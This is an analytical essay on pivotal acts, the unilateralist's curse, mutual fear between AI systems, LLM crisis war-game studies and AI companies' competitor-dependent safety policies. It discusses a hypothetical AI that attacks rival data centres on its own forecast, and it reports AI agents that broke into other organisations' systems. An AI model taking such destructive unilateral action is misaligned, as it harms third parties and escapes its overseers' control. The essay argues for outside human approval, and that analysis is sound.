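Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks no gentler measure would be enough. In MIRI's edition of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that the chips needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, are everywhere and that researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He therefore expects that two years after the leading developer can build a system capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, the most powerful developers would only delay this by all holding back. If the leader builds a weak system because weak systems are safe, another developer will build a strong one six months later.

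Yudkowsky concludes that when only a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act, which is something large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous version. His usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He thinks no act strong enough to stop the other developers is weak enough to be safe.

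If he is right, the battery AI's email to regulators might delay one laboratory but not the others. The gentle rescue is the kind of act he says nobody has found.

Yudkowsky's argument still gives the battery AI little support. He has in mind a task that people choose for an AI they have aligned well enough to carry it out. He compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless its designers actively keep it stable. The battery AI is allowed to attack because of a subtraction in its reward, and nobody has checked whether it is fit for the job. Someone could accept his whole argument and still want the penalty to forbid the attack.

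The argument also holds only if p is very high. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Accepting that risk is reasonable for someone who thinks everyone will otherwise die, but not for someone who puts the danger at a few percent, as most of the surveyed forecasters did.

### What counts as a pivotal act

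The term "pivotal act" is broader than Yudkowsky's example suggests. Researchers first used "pivotal events", which included disasters such as a hostile AI taking over. By late 2021 they used "pivotal act" only for good events that settle the outcome in humanity's favor or make a good outcome much more likely. They kept the definition narrow on purpose, because people looking for funding would be tempted to stretch it to any useful work, which might include a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment.

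This definition doesn't require force. In one standard example, an AI scans the brains of 50 researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so each does about 27 years of work in a day. They might still fail to make AI safe, but they would work much faster than competing developers. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) says many people take the term to mean "deploy AGI to take over the world", and gives an example with all-knowing machine-learning researchers and no central controller. MIRI has been misread in a similar way. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that MIRI described a "minimal aligned AGI", with just enough ability to end the period of acute danger, as a way things might go well, not as something it planned to build.

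The milder examples would fit better with an impact penalty. Creating copies of researchers doesn't damage the rivals' data centres, so a penalty on direct harm wouldn't stop an AI from doing it. But the rivals keep working while the copies do their research, so the danger lasts until the copies find something that other developers will adopt.

Burning the chips might not end the danger either. People could make new chips, and every government would have reason to treat whoever burned the old ones as an enemy. In the running example, that would lower both s and the 40 that the attack leaves.

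### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause extinction, and that some project will eventually build an unsafe AGI if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore shut down the others by force. He argues that a company will have other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can then help regulate the technology.

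Critch also argues that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm years before anyone could carry it out. Employees change jobs and talk, so people at other laboratories learn that this one is willing to invade their property. They become afraid, partly for their physical safety, and respond by racing harder and taking more risks. Inside the laboratory, an attitude of "us against the world" is hard to maintain as the team grows, and colleagues begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. If the team does obtain a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves. Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), adds that an executive should worry about employing people who would carry out such an act against other companies, because they might do the same to the executive's own.

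These objections concern what people intend, and the battery company doesn't intend to attack anyone. But a rival that knows how the battery AI's penalty works can calculate its threshold, and would then have the same reason to be afraid.

A forum post titled *Claim* uses a simple game to argue that credible plans for a pivotal act may lead developers to race. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to speed up. Both value a catastrophe at −1 and the status quo at 0. Whoever builds the first friendly AI immediately controls all further AI development. *Claim* warns that its results weren't carefully checked, but the basic point is easy to reproduce with illustrative numbers. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 if anyone speeds up, winning is worth 1, and losing to the other's friendly AI is worth −0.5. If both speed up, each has an even chance of winning.

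| | Other developer holds back | Other developer speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −0.65 |
| Speed up | 0.4 | −0.125 |

Each developer does better by speeding up, whether or not the other does, so both speed up and end up worse off than if neither had. This happens because coming second brings a large loss, since the winner gets to control everyone else.

### Pivotal processes and the replies

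Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses if an AI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one recklessly, but he objects to an AGI developer being the one to plan it. His alternative is a pivotal process, in which many companies and states each bring about part of the change. For example, they could make the internet much more secure and install pulse emitters in different jurisdictions to shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult, but expects the process to frighten people less and to change the world piece by piece.

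Yudkowsky replied under the post that the example sounds less alarming than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Other commenters argued that a capable AI could probably hack a system built to detect rogue AI, because the system has to process a lot of untrusted data with complicated, constantly updated software. They also said that if an American system falsely detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, its response might look like an attack.

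Replies to the same "Pivotal Act" post on another forum focused on politics. One commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan, and that people who favor pivotal acts have considered the United Nations but doubt that anyone can persuade it to act. Another wrote that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. A third questioned a premise that Critch and Yudkowsky share. This commenter suggested that a safe leading project could protect people by making them more resilient, deterring attacks and helping rivals cooperate, but conceded that a cautious project might not stay in the lead for long.

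Events since 2022 have somewhat strengthened Critch's position. One early critic of his post later wrote that they themselves should lose some credit, since governments had moved marginally closer to stopping dangerous AI work over the previous year. MIRI (2024) reported that an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI had become one of its main objectives in 2023. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its Technical Governance Team published an example of such an agreement in November 2025. Such an agreement would involve many states, as Critch wanted, but they would still have to enforce it, so Yudkowsky's questions about violence remain.

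In the battery case, the dispute depends on how likely outsiders are to respond. If regulators act on the AI's warning with probability r, and the danger otherwise stays at p = 0.95, the warning leaves 95r + 5(1 − r) on average. This is more than the attack's 40 when r is above about 0.39. Yudkowsky would presumably put r much lower. Even if r is low, the AI's company could send the warning first if there was time, and people could decide what to do if it failed.

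### When one developer sets the penalty too loosely

Impact penalties protect the world only if every developer of powerful AI uses one and sets it properly, which seems to strengthen the case for attacking. Suppose nine developers set the penalty weight β to 1 and the tenth sets it to 0.1 so that its AI gets more work done. That weight is low enough for the tenth AI to attack even a world in no danger, and the other nine penalties don't prevent it. Penalties take time to design and computing power to run, and they make an AI less useful, so competition pushes developers towards lower weights.

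Permitting the nine careful AIs to stop the careless one gives each of the nine its own way to do great damage, since each will act on its own forecast of what the tenth will do. This is a reason against giving them permission, even though they may seem to need it.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air and must decide whether to publish the details. Each scientist weighs the benefits and risks honestly, but with some error. If any one of them can publish alone, the decision depends on whoever is most optimistic about publishing. The more scientists there are, the more likely one of them is to misjudge badly enough to publish when they shouldn't, even if all of them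 want what is best.

Suppose ten AIs each have a 5% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold for attack, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one attacks is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

To keep the chance that at least one of the ten AIs attacks down to 5%, each AI's chance of error would have to be about 0.5%. If all ten are copies of one model, their errors will tend to coincide. With a 5% chance of error each, the chance of any attack then falls towards 5%, but when an attack happens, all ten take part.

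Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that the actors share their evidence before deciding, or leave the decision to a vote, a lottery or an existing institution. An actor who can do neither, they suggest, should consider that acting alone makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against acting, and that those decisions are evidence against it.

This can change p a great deal. Suppose each of the ten AIs crosses the threshold 60% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. The battery AI starts at p = 0.5 and finds alarming evidence, which multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 12 and raises p to about 0.92. It then learns that the other nine, with equally good and independent evidence, haven't crossed the threshold. That multiplies the odds by (0.40/0.95)^9, or about 0.0004, and p falls to about 0.005. The evidence will seldom be fully independent, so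 the real correction would be smaller, but an AI that is the only one alarmed should at least ask why the others aren't.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one actor can block something good. If a treaty needs ten states and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails about 40% of the time. This is a problem for Critch's pivotal processes, and a reason to design them to work even if a few actors refuse.

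### When two AIs fear each other

So far the AIs' forecasts have not depended on one another. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people whose forecasts do, in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both may prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar might shoot because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. Schelling asked whether a temptation to strike first, too small to cause an attack by itself, could grow through such expectations until both sides attacked.

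Suppose two companies run AIs with a loss-only penalty that takes expectations first, so each attacks when its p is above 0.5. Let a be an AI's estimate of the chance that the other company causes a catastrophe by accident, and q its estimate of the chance that the other AI attacks. Each AI trusts its own attack to leave the world at 40 but expects an attack by the other to end in catastrophe. Then

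p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − q)

Each AI knows only that the other's value of a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6. An AI that ignores the possibility of being attacked will attack only if its own a is above 0.5, which happens 20% of the time. But each can work this out about the other, so q rises to 0.2, and each repeats the calculation with that value.

| Round of reasoning | q | Value of a above which the AI attacks | Chance of being above it |
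|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 100% |

By the third round both AIs attack, even if each thinks the other company has only a 10% chance of causing an accident. Each AI's fear of the other has become accurate because the other is permitted to attack. An overseer who checked the forecasts would find them correct, as with the AI that provoked its rivals.

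The fear doesn't always grow this far. If each AI expects the other's attack to leave the world at 40, as its own would, the chance of attack levels off at about 28%. If the AIs count losses outcome by outcome, the threshold is about 0.83, and no AI whose a is between 0.1 and 0.6 would attack in the first round, so the fear never starts. But if something else convinced both AIs that the other was about to attack, both would still attack. A penalty on direct harm works better because it stays at 60 however much the AI fears an attack, and an AI that knows the other has the same penalty has less to fear.

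Each company would need a way to check the other's design. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay, published in July, that calls for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, discussing its proposals, said AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the learned numbers that make up a model) so that outside groups could check their work. Schelling's remedy for nuclear weapons was to protect each side's forces so they would survive a first strike, leaving neither side much to gain by going first. Secure backups might do something similar for a laboratory, though they would also make a reckless laboratory harder to stop.

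### Language models in simulated crises

The nearest experimental evidence on how AIs treat a rival they distrust comes from several research groups that had language models play states in a crisis. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* by Rivera and colleagues (2024), tested five models in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each copy chose from a list of 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

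All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to build up arms. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score on the researchers' escalation scale rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare, and came most often from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The models wrote reasons for their actions, and some cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Rivera and colleagues gave examples of this reasoning but did not measure how often a prediction about another country led to an attack.

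Two studies from 2025 suggest that such results depend heavily on the model and the instructions. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. These were single recommendations, so no opponent could respond. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter made two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's war game, and escalation fell substantially throughout the game.

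Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closest to testing two AIs that treat each other as threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw, though some reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides had shown that they would do what they said, the conflict sped up, so being able to predict the opponent didn't calm it.

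GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. This fits Critch's worry about pressure to act before it is too late. The battery AI also has a deadline, because it predicts a catastrophe next spring.

The models in Payne's games constantly referred to the other side's expected conduct, but the design required them to assess their opponent and predict its next move on every turn before choosing their own. The written predictions therefore don't show that a model would have made them unprompted, or that they caused its choice. To test whether such predictions affect the choice, a researcher could give a model the same crisis many times, change only the stated probability that the opponent will attack, and record the probability at which its decision changes. The models also had no impact penalty, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how often an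 AI with one would attack.

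## Safety policies that relax when rivals go ahead

AI companies face a milder version of the battery AI's choice. Each expects others to build dangerous systems whatever it does, and some have written safety policies that allow weaker safeguards if rivals are doing less. None of these policies permits an attack on a rival, but the reasoning is similar because the company judges its own risk against a baseline that already includes the risk from everyone else.

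### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, explains such policies as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't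 promise to follow alone.

Two duties to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The first applies when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither duty applies when a reckless competitor is close behind, which is the case most like a catastrophic baseline. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when neither duty applies.

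The company can also argue that its own systems add little to the risk others impose anyway, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If it relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must use its published Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. When this argument plays a major role, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must also approve them.

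Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company can decide before they finish.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects an internal advisory group's recommendations, and a Board committee provides oversight. In 2026, OpenAI still called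 the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a broader clause. The company recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What loosens the rules | A competitor has, or may soon have, a comparable model and can't show that it is safe | A competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
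| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus Board and Trust if marginal risk matters greatly | Leadership, with oversight by a Board committee |
| Evidence | A comparison with competitors, with no fixed standard of proof | Rigorous confirmation that the risk has changed |
| Publication | A Risk Report, with some redactions | A public acknowledgment |
| Floor | Measures planned whatever others do, such as existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards more protective than the competitor's |

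Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under the two policies. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been reckless before it loosens any requirement. Anthropic must delay because of its lead only if it has clear evidence that rivals are far behind, so uncertainty releases it from that duty. OpenAI's condition is also an event that outsiders can check, while Anthropic's depends partly on a forecast of what competitors will soon build, though that is much easier to forecast than whether they will cause a catastrophe.

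### What the marginal argument assumes

The marginal argument works like the discount the battery AI gets on harm that a catastrophe would soon have swallowed. Suppose a company's systems carry a 5% risk of catastrophe with full safeguards and 20% without them, and its rivals carry an independent risk r. (These numbers are illustrative.) Dropping the safeguards raises the total risk by

(1 − r) × 15 percentage points

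The increase is 10.5 points if r is 30% but less than one point if r is 95%, so the more dangerous a company thinks its rivals are, the less its own carelessness seems to matter.

This calculation treats r, the risk from rivals, as fixed. If the rivals respond by dropping their own safeguards, and r rises from 30% to 40%, the total risk goes from 33.5% to 52%, an increase of 18.5 points. Anthropic argues that pausing can also raise r, because a careful company that pauses loses its influence over the rest.

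Critics doubt that the companies will use this freedom well. Fortune (2025) reported that some criticism of OpenAI's revised framework centred on the clause about rivals. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it leaves questions about the level of assurance open. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats Anthropic's change as a matter of trust, because the company abandoned a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious public goals.

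People also disagree about how much a company loses by falling behind. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has since conceded that a company that is behind can still move others towards better practices, though less strongly. That weakens the case for loosening safeguards to keep up.

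### What rivals did in autumn 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for leading developers to slow down together, but The Next Web notes that it did not pause alone. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training and slowed some releases after AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that neither company was stopping altogether.

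In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

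Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November. The company had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

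Google seems to have kept releasing new models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

These events show that rivals' conduct isn't fixed, but they don't establish how much one company's restraint affects another's. OpenAI's pledge was a direct response to Anthropic's, but it was a promise to admit evaluators, which is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. The pauses in late summer followed security incidents, so both companies might have paused even without an example to follow. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a company that races in order to lead on safety also gives its competitors a reason to race.

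Anthropic's delay is better evidence about the clauses themselves. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on the models it expected to build and didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold. Amodei puts the leading American developers only a few months apart, so Anthropic probably lacked the clear evidence of a lead that would have obliged it to wait, but it waited anyway. A company can wait even when its policy lets it go ahead, whereas the battery AI attacks as soon as the penalty falls below the gain.

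### An approval rule for AI systems

Under both policies, the party that gains from loosening the rules also judges whether its rivals have been reckless enough to justify it. An AI that calculates its own penalty is in the same position, and it needs a stricter check than a company does, since training can distort its forecast and nobody can undo an attack. A designer could adopt the following rule, which goes further than either company's policy:

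- The AI may report any forecast about its rivals.
- The AI's forecast may raise a penalty but never lower one.
- Only people outside the developer's chain of command may lower a penalty, after they have checked the forecast, and only for a named action.

In the battery case, the penalty for the attack stays at 60 until somebody approves a lower one, so at β = 1 the attack scores −50 whatever the AI believes. Sending regulators proof of the danger gains 9 and has a penalty of 5, so the AI can do that without waiting for approval. This is the larger-of-two-penalties remedy with a human override, so the AI is still penalized for selling the rivals a dangerous component.

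Reviewers have to approve a specific action rather than a forecast, because approving a forecast would also loosen the limits on the AI's other actions. If they accepted a p of 0.95 for all purposes, the AI could again dump battery waste with almost no penalty shortly before the predicted disaster.

The reviewers should come from outside the company because its managers also want to save the battery project and may have no information about the rivals except what the AI gives them. The nearest existing model is the evaluators Amodei describes. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists their access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and their freedom to publish with limited exceptions. But their job is to check the company that hosts them, and testing a forecast about a rival requires knowing what the rival is doing. If OpenAI carries out its pledge,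 one organisation could have staff inside both companies. It could then at least tell one company whether its fears about the other were plausible, if confidentiality rules allowed it.

Confirming a forecast wouldn't give evaluators authority to approve an attack on data centres abroad, but they could take the evidence to a government. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes Amodei's proposed legislation, which would let regulators block training or deployment they judged unacceptably risky. A regulator with that power could stop a rival under its jurisdiction without destroying anything.

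Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan fails if the regulator does, and that Amodei has no proposal for keeping officials honest. The approval rule has the same weakness. Requiring two independent approvals would let through fewer false alarms but block more true ones. If each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones, the two together would approve only 0.25% of false alarms but reject 36% of true ones.

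### When there is no time to ask

If the catastrophe is 10 days away and a review takes 30 days, waiting for approval has the same effect as being refused. If nothing gentler than the attack would work, following the rule still leaves people better off on average than attacking, unless more than 60% of the AI's urgent alarms are true.

That standard is hard to meet. For an AI that started from the experts' forecast for 2030, even a small risk of false alarms capped p at about 23%. At that probability, refusing leaves the world at 77 on average, while attacking leaves it at 40. But if an alarm really is 95% likely to be true, refusing leaves the world at 5 on average, so the rule leads to a much worse outcome than attacking would.

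Reviewers could shorten the wait by being on call and by approving mild measures in advance, such as preserving evidence or contacting a named official at night. OpenAI has set a much shorter deadline for a related problem. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model, and to pause automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. The approval rule should likewise treat no reply as a refusal.

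An exception for emergencies would defeat the rule, because an AI that gained from attacking could investigate quietly and report the danger only once it was too late for anyone to check. The designer should instead require a report as soon as the probability p passes a low threshold, such as 5%, and accept that reviewers will spend most of their time on false alarms.
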